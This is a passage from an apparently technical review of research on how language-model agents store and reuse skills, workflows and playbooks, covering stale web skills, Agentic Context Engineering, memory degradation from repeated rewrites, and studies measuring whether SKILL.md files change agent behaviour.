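| Redesigned | Pop-up | 16.9% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 19.1% | 15.4% |

On the old site, altered details lowered success by about 5 points and the pop-up by about 24, while the redesign alone lowered it by about 11. Chen and colleagues summarize the results across the old and redesigned sites combined, where success was 41.0% with no further change, 35.2% with altered details and 18.7% with the pop-up. The skill-failure rate, the share of skill calls that failed while running, rose from 9.8% with no further change to 16.7% with altered details and 27.6% with the pop-up. This rate excludes Agent Workflow Memory, whose workflows are text that the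 agent never calls.

The pop-up probably hurts most because it makes even a correct step fail. After a redesign, the agent can often find the same button somewhere else. With a pop-up in the way, it has to close the window before continuing, and a routine learned on a site without pop-ups doesn't include that step. On one Magento task, an agent using ASI had to find reviews containing the word "decent", but its clicks repeatedly timed out. It noticed that something was wrong and asked whether it could proceed, but never closed the window. Of the 29 Magento tasks that this agent solved without the pop-up but failed with it, 26 ended because the agent ran out of steps.

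These results show that web agents handle interruptions poorly, but they are weaker evidence about stale skills. The benchmark has no agent without skills for comparison, and a pop-up would hinder such an agent too. Agents also seldom used the skills they had learned. ASI averaged 0.16 skill calls per task and WALT 0.09, so most of the lost successes must have come from tasks in which the agent called no skill. The skill-failure rate can also mislead, because a function can run without an error and still do nothing useful. SkillWeaver's functions failed in only about 2% of calls, yet it had the lowest success rate under every condition.

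Relearning the skills is an obvious remedy for a redesign. Chen and colleagues had ASI learn again on the new version of Magento, but reported results only with altered details or a pop-up added. With the new skills, ASI scored 35.1% with altered details and 14.9% with a pop-up, slightly below the 36.8% and 16.7% it scored with the old ones. Each gap is about two tasks, so relearning made little difference in these conditions. It might still help on a redesigned site without these additions, where a benefit seems most likely.

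### Which details go out of date first

Some workflows contain details that the placeholders should have removed. One forum workflow in Wang and colleagues' paper begins by clicking element 42, which was the "Forums" link on the page the agent saw. If the site's designers add a menu item, that number may refer to something else. Hidden element names and tags break almost as easily. Chen and colleagues note that recorded tests of web applications have long had the same problem, mostly because developers change these names or rearrange pages, and less often because they remove a feature.

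The type of control can change too. On one Magento task, the agent had learned to choose an order status from a selection menu. After Chen and colleagues changed the page, the menu appeared as a table header, and the agent kept trying to select from it until it ran out of steps. Menu positions and page addresses last longer but often change in a redesign. The purpose of a routine, such as filtering orders by status before reading the newest one, probably lasts longest.

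A workflow can leave out most fragile details without much loss in performance. When Wang and colleagues rewrote coded actions as plain sentences, step success on Mind2Web was 45.4%, versus 45.1% with the code, although slightly fewer whole tasks succeeded. With GPT-3.5, replacing descriptions of the page with its HTML lowered step success from 34.6% to 33.8%. "Open the Forums section" is therefore a better instruction than "click element 42". However, plain text does not prevent failures caused by pop-ups, as the Agent Workflow Memory results show.

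### Checks for a stale routine

Just before the agent acts on a page element, the harness can check whether the element exists, is visible and enabled, and has nothing covering it. Chen and colleagues built this check into a method called MPCR, in which the agent proposes two actions and a model uses the results to choose between them. Adding MPCR to Agent Workflow Memory raised average success on Magento from 28.1% to 36.1%.

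The check accounts for only part of such gains. In a separate Magento test with ASI's skills, success was 32.7% with the agent's first proposal, 37.0% with a choice between two proposals, and 39.2% when the check informed that choice. The check works better as information for the model than as a rule, since success fell to 27.9% when the check alone picked the action.

After each step that uses a routine, a harness could run a second check, testing whether the routine visibly changed the page. ASI accepts a new skill only if every call to it passes this test. The harness could count repeated failures against a routine and eventually remove it, much as ExpeL uses votes to remove bad lessons.

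The stored routine also needs a record of where it came from. Ding and colleagues warn that old memory can override what an agent currently sees because nothing marks it as expired. A workflow could include the date, the website version and a link to the original run, so that an upgrade from GitLab 12 to 16 would prompt a retest.

The retest should include a task with a known answer, because some stale routines produce no error. In one Magento task, the agent had to find the total of the last five completed orders. On the old version, it opened the order list and gave the correct total after five steps. On the new version, it reported an outdated figure in its first action without opening the list, so a check for missing buttons or failed clicks would not have caught the mistake.

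## Agentic Context Engineering: a playbook the agent keeps editing

Agent Workflow Memory only adds routines. In Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a 2025 method, the agent also edits its playbook, which is a list of lessons. It changes one entry at a time because language models tend to lose details when they rewrite long notes. ACE produced large gains in its original tests. When other researchers reran it in 2026, some playbooks helped a great deal and others did serious harm, and the agent's record of which lessons had helped was a poor guide to which playbooks were helpful or harmful.

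### Notes rewritten after every problem

ACE builds on a simpler method, *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), in which a model answers each problem with its current notes in view. Given a second prompt, the model then judges its own answer and writes a new version of the notes, without being told the correct answer. In another version, the model looks up three similar earlier problems and revises its notes before answering.

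The method worked best on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-4o normally solved 10% of these puzzles. Early in a series of 100, it wrote a Python program that tried every combination, saved the program in its notes and reused it, which raised its score to 99%. With the same instructions but empty notes, it solved 19%, so most of the gain came from the saved program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and improved only from 12% to 14%.

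Other gains came less from the notes. Claude's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 23.3% to 50.0%, but the new instructions alone brought it to 36.7%. The notes therefore added four correct answers out of 30. GPT-4o lost 9 points on engineering questions with the basic version. Smaller models gained little, and Suzgun and colleagues explain that these models solved too few problems to have good strategies to save.

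The model also sometimes lost its old notes during a rewrite. Instead of copying them out, it wrote a line saying that it had preserved the previous content, and the new version contained that line in place of the notes.

### Three roles and separate entries

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, divide the work among three roles, which one model can play with different prompts.

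The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context window. The Reflector reads the trajectory and any feedback, such as error messages or test results, and works out what went wrong or right. It states a lesson and tags the playbook entries as helpful, harmful or neutral. The Curator compares the lesson with the playbook and proposes entries only for what is missing. An ordinary program then adds the new entries, updates the counts of helpful and harmful tags, and merges entries with nearly the same meaning.

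Here is an invented entry for an agent that manages a calendar, followed by two edits:

```
After task 12
[cal-07] helpful=0 harmful=0 :: The calendar returns times in UTC.
  Convert them to the user's time zone before comparing dates.

After task 15
[cal-07] helpful=1 harmful=0 :: (same text)

After task 21
[cal-07] helpful=1 harmful=1 :: (same text)
[cal-19] helpful=0 harmful=0 :: All-day events have a date but no time.
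  Do not convert them, or they may move to the day before.
```

In task 15, the agent followed the entry and succeeded. In task 21, it converted an all-day event, got the wrong day and failed, so the Reflector tagged the entry as harmful and the Curator added an exception as a new entry, leaving the original wording unchanged. In the prompts that Zhang, Hu and colleagues published, the Curator can only add entries, so an agent reading this playbook has to combine the rule and the exception itself.

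### What a rewrite loses

Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed ACE this way after seeing Dynamic Cheatsheet fail on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents run errands by writing code for simulated apps such as email and payments. After 60 steps, the agent's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. The agent scored 63.7% without any notes, so the rewrite turned a 3-point gain into a 6.6-point loss. This is one case from one system, so we can't tell from it how often such collapses happen.

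Notes can also lose details gradually, because the model has to copy each detail into every new version. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving a given detail, the detail has only a 55% chance of surviving 60 rewrites. A summary is also most likely to drop the most useful details, such as the fact that one particular app returns a list of ID numbers instead of full records. The model could produce general advice like "check the output format" without any notes, but it can't produce a specific fact like this one, so the agent may have to fail again to rediscover it.

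Because the playbook stores lessons as separate entries, the model can add a lesson about calendars without copying out the ones about payments. On AppWorld's normal test tasks, agents completed 76.2% with the full ACE method, 67.3% without these incremental updates, and 63.7% with no playbook. Most of the gain therefore depended on editing entries separately.

Separate entries don't prevent every loss, however. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 learn from a stream of ARC-AGI visual puzzles. They kept the puzzles and their order the same and varied only what the model could do to its notes.

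| What the model may do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Banning rewrites added 7 points, and hiding the old lessons added another 20. Earlier mistakes apparently affect the lessons a model writes next. ACE's Curator could have the same problem because it reads the existing playbook to avoid duplicates. Even the best lessons did worse than the original records, because the model lost information when it first summarized the records.

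The paper's best-known result is that GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 53% on 19 puzzles it had solved without notes. The model was given notes that had been updated over ten rounds from correct solutions to those same puzzles. This result exaggerates the damage, because choosing puzzles the model had solved sets the starting score at 100%. A larger test used 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least once in ten runs. Notes made from correct solutions still led to a large loss after ten rounds of updates, with average accuracy falling from 58.5% without notes to 55.1% after one round and 38.5% after ten.

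### Results with and without correct answers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles. In some tests, the agent built its playbook on training tasks and then stopped editing it. In others, it updated the playbook after each test task. The AppWorld column averages four scores, for individual tasks and for groups of related tasks, each at two levels of difficulty. In FiNER, the model labels figures in financial reports with one of 139 types, and in Formula, it calculates financial quantities.

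| Method | Learns from | Sees correct answers | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | | | 42.4% | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| ACE | Training tasks | Yes | 59.4% | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| ACE | Training tasks | No | 57.2% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Test tasks | Yes | | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Test tasks | No | 51.9% | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| ACE | Test tasks | Yes | | 76.7% | 76.5% |
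| ACE | Test tasks | No | 56.1% | 67.3% | 78.5% |

ACE scores 59.5% in the paper's main AppWorld table after first building a playbook on training tasks. Without that step, its lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet shrinks from 7.6 percentage points to 4.2.

ACE needed correct answers much less on AppWorld than on FiNER. An AppWorld agent runs code and can learn from error messages, but a model gets no such signal when it labels a figure incorrectly on FiNER. Without correct answers, ACE's gain on FiNER almost disappeared when it learned from training tasks, and it scored 3.4 points below the baseline when it learned from test tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet, also without correct answers, scored below the baseline on both finance benchmarks.

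"Agentic Context Engineering" tests how much bad feedback ACE can tolerate by instructing the Reflector to write harmful lessons at fixed intervals on FiNER. Accuracy was 77.0% with one harmful lesson every ten steps, 76.1% with one every five, and 66.7% when every lesson was harmful. These results suggest that ACE can tolerate occasional errors. But the remaining lessons came from a Reflector that saw the correct answers, so the test is weak evidence about an agent that has no reliable feedback and may misjudge many tasks in the same way.

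The playbook also increases the amount of text the agent processes. On AppWorld, the agent processed about 366,000 input tokens per task with ACE and 172,000 without. Much of this text repeats from step to step, and providers charge less for repeated text, so the cost rises less than the token count. Updating the playbook is cheap because the model writes only the new entries. On FiNER, the updates cost $2.90 with ACE and $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

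### Repeat experiments in 2026

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, ran ACE with three open models on AppWorld, ALFWorld's household chores and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Across 11 combinations of model, benchmark and type of feedback, agents scored 54.4 out of 100 without a playbook and 51.2 with one.

They also tested Dynamic Cheatsheet in eight combinations. Scores averaged 53.8 without notes, 51.6 with ACE and 61.3 with Dynamic Cheatsheet, which reverses the original ranking. ACE fell below the baseline because of one combination, in which Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.4 on AppWorld without a playbook and 19.2 with playbooks from a Reflector that received only pass/fail results for each task. In the other seven combinations, ACE gained 6 points on average and Dynamic Cheatsheet gained 8.

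More worryingly, playbooks built by the same procedure led to very different scores. Pham and colleagues built three for each combination. When the Reflector could see the result of every test on AppWorld, the Qwen model scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with its three playbooks. The runs that produced them differed only in the order of the training tasks and random variation in the model's output.

One rule shows why the agent didn't notice the harm. Every AppWorld task ends with a call that marks it as complete, and the agent should attach an answer only if the task asks for one. One playbook included a rule to always attach an answer. With rules like this in its prompt, the agent gave an answer in 69.0% of the tasks that didn't require one, compared with 37.5% without them. The Reflector tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Because the rule applied to every task, the Reflector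 credited it for every success and had no runs without it for comparison. A Reflector that was shown which tests had failed wrote no such rule.

The counts of helpful tags are therefore weak evidence. Across 81 groups of lessons, the rank correlation between these counts and the measured effect on success was only 0.21. When Pham and colleagues kept only the entries with the best tags, the first playbook still did harm in three of the four combinations where it had done harm before.

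Their remedy applies paired evaluation to parts of a playbook. They sort the lessons into eight groups by topic and include each group in a random half of the practice runs. If the agent passes 60% of runs with a group and 70% without it, they drop the group. They then try the shortened playbooks, the full ones and no playbook on fresh practice runs, and keep whichever scores best. This raised ACE's average from 51.2 to 67.2. Choosing among three full playbooks and no playbook reached 66.1, so most of the improvement came from testing a playbook before using it.

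Zhang, Lin and colleagues also reran ACE and compared it with simply giving the agent records of earlier runs. The table averages their results over four models on AppWorld and three on ALFWorld.

| Benchmark | No memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE | ACE with correct answers | Records of earlier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 50.0% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 50.8% | 55.3% |
| ALFWorld | 61.7% | 63.0% | 70.7% | 74.7% | 87.7% |

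ACE helped with household chores but hardly at all on AppWorld, where it had originally done well. The records helped more on both. Suzgun and colleagues found the opposite on the AIME, where Claude scored 26.7% with its full history and 50.0% with curated notes. Poor records may explain this, since Claude normally got more than three quarters of those questions wrong and its history probably contained many wrong answers.

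Stronger models have this problem too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let four recent models inspect, revise and delete their own notes over 400 steps of puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without notes, 58% at its best and 48% at the end. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, peaked at 80% and finished at 68%. Picking the best score afterwards exaggerates the decline, but GPT-5.5 still finished 10 points below its score without notes.

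Other groups now use ACE as a baseline. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), an agent also revises its procedure for building the context. The paper reports higher accuracy than ACE on training tasks, with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts.

### Agents copy what they have stored

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when agents see records of their own earlier work and a new task closely resembles a stored one, their output tends to resemble the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake. If the agent then stores the new run, it has two bad examples to copy in later tasks.

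The researchers tested this with three agents running GPT-4o-mini. One answers questions about patient records by writing code, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. All began with a small set of stored examples.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
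| Runs that a language model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus records that led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Storing every run was worse than storing nothing new, although it gave the agent far more examples. To confirm that errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same driving examples but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and for the agent that stored every run, the improvement grew as it completed more tasks.

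Deletion helped only when the check on the agent's results was reliable. The deletion rule removes a record once the agent has used it several times with poor results on average. When a language model judged those results, the rule lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%. With the strict check, also deleting rarely used records reduced the patient-record agent's memory from 1,012 records to 248, and the agent still scored 42.9%. The strict check stands in for a human reviewer, and few deployed agents have a reviewer for every task.

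Discarding failed runs can lose useful lessons. *ReasoningBank* (2025) draws general strategies from both successes and failures, much as Reflexion and ExpeL learned from failed attempts. An agent shown a failed run as an example may copy it, but a lesson drawn from that run can describe the mistake to avoid. To draw that lesson, the system still has to recognize that the run failed.

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that runs made under the lesson's influence stay in memory, and the model can derive the same lesson from them again. Their evidence for this cycle is only a correlation between earlier and later lessons. In a more direct test, the agent wrote guidance for each task from its stored runs, then either kept the guidance for later tasks or discarded it. Discarding it gave better results in all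 four comparisons. The gain ranged from 3.3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next to 28 points for Llama-4-Scout, both on ALFWorld. Llama-4-Scout's success rate was 54.7% when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it.

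## What a skill changes in the agent's behaviour

In the repeat tests of ACE, plain records of earlier runs often helped agents more than the lessons drawn from them. By contrast, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Agent Skills* that, on average, agents did better with a SKILL.md file that a model had condensed from their earlier runs than with the cleaned-up runs themselves. After comparing trajectories, they concluded that skills mostly steady an agent's behaviour and seldom give it new knowledge. Skills made from successful runs did score higher, but this explanation is much less certain because it rests on labels that a language model assigned afterwards.

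### The same runs in two forms

Jiang and colleagues took tasks from SkillsBench and from two sets of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Pro, and kept only those that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For each task they drew five of the agent's runs, in mixtures ranging from all successes to all failures. They turned each set of five into a workflow memory (routines drawn from an agent's own runs) and, separately, into a skill. The model that wrote the skills had to list the steps in order, the common failures and a final check, and to leave out file paths and task-specific data. Agents then attempted the same tasks five times under each condition.

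| Source runs | Codex, Terminal-Bench 2.0: workflow memory | Codex, Terminal-Bench 2.0: skill | Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro: workflow memory | Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro: skill | Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench-Pro: workflow memory | Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench-Pro: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 59.4% | 59.4% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| 5 successes | 44.5% | 75.5% | 73.3% | 74.5% | 53.1% | 66.9% |
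| 4 successes, 1 failure | 40.0% | 72.9% | 73.3% | 79.4% | 69.2% | 63.1% |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 41.9% | 78.1% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 64.6% | 54.6% |
| 2 successes, 3 failures | 36.8% | 68.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 68.5% | 50.8% |
| 1 success, 4 failures | 27.1% | 71.0% | 61.2% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 56.9% |
| 5 failures | 28.4% | 51.6% | 47.9% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 46.2% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex passed 59.4% of attempts with no memory. With five successful source runs, it passed 44.5% using the workflow memory and 75.5% using the skill. It still passed 71.0% using a skill made from one success and four failures. A skill made only from failures left it at 51.6%, below its pass rate with no memory.

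The results on Terminal-Bench-Pro are less favourable to skills. Codex did about equally well with the skill and the workflow memory. Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worse with the skill than with the workflow memory in five of the six mixtures, and in three of them it did worse than with no memory.

For both agents on all three benchmarks, skills made only from successes raised the score, while skills made only from failures lowered it. But the agents were repeating tasks the skills came from, so these results are weak evidence of how the skills would work on new tasks.

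For their main comparison, Jiang and colleagues took one Codex run for each combination of task, mixture and condition, which gave 528 matched sets of three runs. The agent succeeded in 59.1% of runs with no memory, 55.9% with workflow memories and 61.9% with skills. Skills led workflow memories by 6.06 percentage points (95% interval 0.76 to 11.36). They led no memory by 2.84 points (95% interval −2.27 to 7.95), so this sample can't show that the skills helped at all. Both intervals may be too narrow, because the 528 sets cover only 88 tasks.

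The leads are larger in the full set of Codex runs, at about 13 points over workflow memories and 11 over no memory when every task counts equally. Most of the lead over workflow memories comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it averages 33 points, compared with 5 on SkillsBench and less than 1 on Terminal-Bench-Pro.

The two conditions differed in placement as well as format. The workflow memory was in the task instruction, whereas the skill was in a folder for the agent to open. In the matched sample, Codex ran out of time in 10.6% of runs with workflow memories and 1.7% of runs with no memory. Extra text in the instruction might cause this whatever its format. Swapping the two placements would separate the effects of format and placement, but the study did not include that test.

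The gain from a skill depends on more than its brevity. On 26 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, Gemini CLI passed 50.0% of attempts with no memory, 47.7% with a short plan based on the task instruction, and 59.2% with a compact template for testing the work, based on earlier runs. With a skill made from successful runs, it passed 79.2%.

### Classifying successes and failures

To see what changed inside the runs, Jiang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe 240 runs in its own words. They merged the 238 usable descriptions into 12 types of outcome with a language model's help. A person who independently sorted the same descriptions agreed with the model on 95.8% of them. A language model then read excerpts from each of the 528 matched sets, along with the results and the skill, and assigned each run one of the 12 types. The table shows the main types of failure.

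| Type of failure | No memory | Workflow memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty setup of the computing environment | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Output in the wrong format | 7.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Background service mishandled | 2.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Wrong algorithm or logic | 8.3% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Work checked without running it | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Out of time | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Skill misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

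Skills seem to prevent practical slips, such as a missing software package or a badly formatted file. Once an agent has found a setup that works, a skill can record it. Skills did much less to prevent wrong algorithms and careless checking.

Skills also introduced some failures. Failures in carrying out or checking the work (the first five rows, plus corrupted shell commands) fell from 37.3% of runs with no memory to 23.5% with skills. The remaining types, mostly timeouts and misused skills, rose from 3.6% to 14.8%, offsetting most of that improvement. Some of the shift may be due to labelling, since the judge could call the same mistake a logic error in a run without a skill and a misapplied skill in a run with one.

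In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how closely agents follow the skills they read. They wrote checks for the requirements of 79 real skills and ran eight models on 177 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code opened the right skill in 96.6% of runs but met only 61% of the requirements in those runs.

Three other models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, opened the skill in only about a third of their Claude Code runs. They met 58% to 64% of the requirements when they opened it and, by subtraction, about 37% when they didn't. Reading a skill therefore seems to change an agent's behaviour a fair amount, though the agents still missed 36% to 42% of the requirements after opening it. The agents chose when to open the skill, so the two groups of runs may also differ in other ways.

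### Order of actions or missing knowledge

For each matched set, the judge also classified the skill's effect as giving a usable procedure, supplying missing knowledge, warning of a pitfall, having no real effect or misleading the agent. It chose a usable procedure in 65.7% of cases and missing knowledge in 4.5%. Jiang and colleagues infer that skills work by stabilizing what the agent does, for example by settling which setup steps to run and which checks to make.

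The two answers are hard to tell apart. The paper's example is a task about speeding up a web shop. The checkout had to contact outside services and respond within 800 milliseconds. With no memory, the agent produced a checkout that responded in 7 milliseconds but failed a test for whether it had contacted the services. With the workflow memory, the checkout waited for two requests to finish before sending a third, and took 915 milliseconds. The skill advised sending a dependent request as soon as the data it needs arrives, and the agent using it passed every test. That advice concerns the order of actions, but it is also a programming technique that the agent had not used in the other two runs.

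The definition of a usable procedure covers any ordering, checklist, tool sequence or verification plan. The writing prompt required every skill to contain steps and a check, so almost any skill an agent used would qualify. The choice of tasks also favoured this answer, because the agent had already solved each one at least once without help and so seldom lacked essential knowledge. In SkillsBench, by contrast, no agent completed the hedge fund task until a skill explained where to find the filings.

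The labels also look unreliable. The human checks covered the 12 types of outcome but not the judge's explanations of how skills had acted. For runs with no skill, 55 of the judge's 528 labels (10.4%) described a success guided by a skill. Each task had a single run without memory, which appeared in six sets. Because 55 isn't a multiple of six, the judge must have labelled at least one run differently in different sets.

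Under a stricter definition, the result is nearly the opposite. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared single runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without a skill on 49 tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench. The pass ratio rose by only 0.3 points with the skill, but a rule-based program found 522 changes in behaviour. The skill supplied a sequence of steps missing from the other run in only about 11 of these. Extra handling of edge cases and text copied from the skill where it didn't belong were far more common, with about 185 instances each. Zhou and colleagues did not check their rules against human judgement, so their counts are no more certain than the judge's labels.

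In one reported case, the order of actions in a skill did harm. The skill, which was about writing prompts, ended with a step to commit and document the work. Without the skill, the agent went on to validate its code. With it, the agent stopped after the final step, and its pass ratio fell from 100% to 80%.

Changing the skill's text is a better test than labelling trajectories. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, divided three SkillsBench skills into 9 to 11 blocks and tried every possible combination of blocks. They score each block by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one member adds to a group:

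φ = average over k of [average of v(S with the block) − v(S)]

Here S is a version of the skill that contains k of the other blocks, and v is its success rate. The average covers every k from zero to all of the other blocks, so a block that helps only when others are present still gets credit.

The most valuable blocks told the agent what to do under a specific condition. In a factory scheduling skill, one block told the agent to keep each job on its usual machine unless this delayed the start by six or more time units, in which case it should consider other machines. This block raised the success rate by almost 12 points on average. In another skill, a sentence explaining why Word splits up placeholder text lowered the rate by about 2 points. These results support part of the claim about steadying action, but they come from only three skills, and the researchers identified the pattern after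 seeing which blocks had scored well.

If skills helped mainly by giving agents a sequence of steps, agents should do better with a checklist than with a set of principles. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) rewrote the skills for 30 SkillsBench tasks in both forms, trying to keep the content the same.

| Skill | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
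|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| Principles and decision rules | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Step-by-step checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Agents did much better with any version of the skill than with none. The checklist version scored 0.7 points higher than the principles version with GPT-5.5 and 6.7 points lower with DeepSeek, but neither difference is statistically significant. The intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction, but most of the benefit clearly remained without a checklist.

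A plausible procedure can also add nothing, if the model would have taken the same steps without it. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, had a model write skills for data work without attempting the tasks, then put them in the prompts of nine model configurations. The models passed 68.3% of 56 tasks with no skill, 67.5% with the relevant skill and 66.9% with an equally long skill about office supplies. Removing the worked examples or the reference notes made no significant difference. These results come from older models giving single answers.

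Skills help when they tell the agent what to do in a situation it would otherwise handle badly. The evidence favours this claim over the broader one in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. It is often impossible to tell from a trajectory whether the agent lacked the knowledge or just failed to apply it.

### Hiding the outcomes and changing the harness

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the model writing a skill needs information about which source runs succeeded. The table gives pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for skills written with and without that information.

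| Source runs | Codex, outcomes shown | Codex, outcomes hidden | Gemini CLI, outcomes shown | Gemini CLI, outcomes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 successes | 75.5% | 76.8% | 79.2% | 42.3% |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 78.1% | 58.7% | 74.6% | 40.0% |
| 5 failures | 51.6% | 38.7% | 47.7% | 43.1% |

When the runs were a mix of good and bad, hiding the outcomes from the writer lowered Codex's score by 19 points and Gemini's by 35. This is probably because a writer who can't tell good runs from bad may recommend a step that caused a failure.

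The paper says that hiding the outcomes has little effect when all the source runs succeeded. That is true of Codex here but not of Gemini, which lost 37 points even though there were no failed runs to mislead the writer. The writer's instructions had also changed, and now warned against assuming without evidence that a run had succeeded. That warning may have made the skills more tentative, or the model may have written worse ones by chance.

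On Terminal-Bench-Pro, Gemini scored higher in three of the six mixtures when the writer wasn't told which runs had succeeded. Telling the writer is still sensible, but how much it helps is very uncertain.

The same study gave Gemini CLI the workflow memories and skills made from Codex runs. The model changed along with the harness, so this comparison can't isolate the harness's effect, and the paper's written findings include no conclusion from it. *Skill-Use* is a cleaner comparison because it ran the same models in two harnesses. When GPT-5.5 opened a skill, it met 62.5% of the requirements in Claude Code and 49.0% in Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the skill in 32.4% of runs in Claude Code and 65.0% in Codex. A skill that works well in one harness may therefore be left unopened or only partly followed in another.

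### More skills, lower precision, the same success rate

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues put between 5 and 100 skills in the agent's folder for SkillsBench tasks. The right skill was always among them, unlike in Liu and colleagues' search among 34,000 skills. The others were random, similar or dissimilar skills.

Precision, the share of the skills an agent opens that are right for the task, fell from 29.6% with 5 skills to 3.3% with 100, averaged over Gemini CLI and Codex running GPT-5.4. Task success was 36.4% with 5 skills and 39.3% with 100.

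Both results are possible because precision falls whenever an agent opens more wrong skills, even if it still opens the right one. For example, if an agent opens every skill in the folder in two thirds of its runs and none in the rest, it will read the right skill in 67% of runs whatever the size of the folder. But its average precision will be 13% with 5 skills and 0.67% with 100.

Gemini's figures come close to this. It opened the right skill in 68% of runs with 5 skills in the folder and 65% with 100, while its precision fell from 16.9% to 0.7%. Codex was more selective, but it also opened the right skill about as often in the largest folders as in the smallest.

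The experiment had no condition without skills, so the steady success rate doesn't show that the agents coped well with a crowded folder. Gemini's success rate stayed between 36% and 39%. In the SkillsBench tests by Li and colleagues, the same model and harness scored 36.0% without skills and 60.8% with them. The settings may differ, but the 36% to 39% range is close to the score without skills, so Gemini may have gained little from its skills even when there were only five.

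The larger losses that Song and Wei found are compatible with this result, because on their tasks there was a known benefit to lose.

When agents only had to name the right skill, not do the task, their precision was much higher and fell only from 70.0% to 63.7%. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports a steeper decline in another selection test, from 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills to 64% with 256. Skills that resembled one another caused most of the difficulty for Jiang and colleagues' agents.

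Opening every skill costs money even when it doesn't harm the result. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) ran Codex on all of SkillsBench, and the average task used 1.93 million tokens with a library of 500 skills and 5.84 million with 2,000. When a search tool picked the skills, the average stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 million.

### Skill Following: apparent gains and real ones

Comparing the runs in which an agent used a skill with the runs in which it didn't can be a badly misleading way to judge skills, as Cho and Park (2026) show in *Skill Following*. The agent decides when to look for a skill, so if it looks mostly on easy tasks, the runs with a skill will have a high success rate even if the skills do harm.

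Their remedy is a paired evaluation, with and without access to a skill library, that counts only the tasks on which the agent searched and received a skill. They call the result the retrieval-invoked actual-use effect, or RAE:

RAE = (b − c) / n

Here n is the number of tasks on which the agent retrieved a skill, b is how many of those it solved only with access to the library, and c is how many it solved only without it.

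In an invented example, an agent searches for skills on 50 easy tasks and skips 50 hard ones. Without the library, it would solve 40 of the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones. With the library, it solves two easy tasks it would have failed but fails six it would have solved, so it solves 36. Its success rate is 72% on the tasks where it searched and 40% on the others, so skills appear to add 32 points. The RAE, however, is (2 − 6) / 50, or −8 points.

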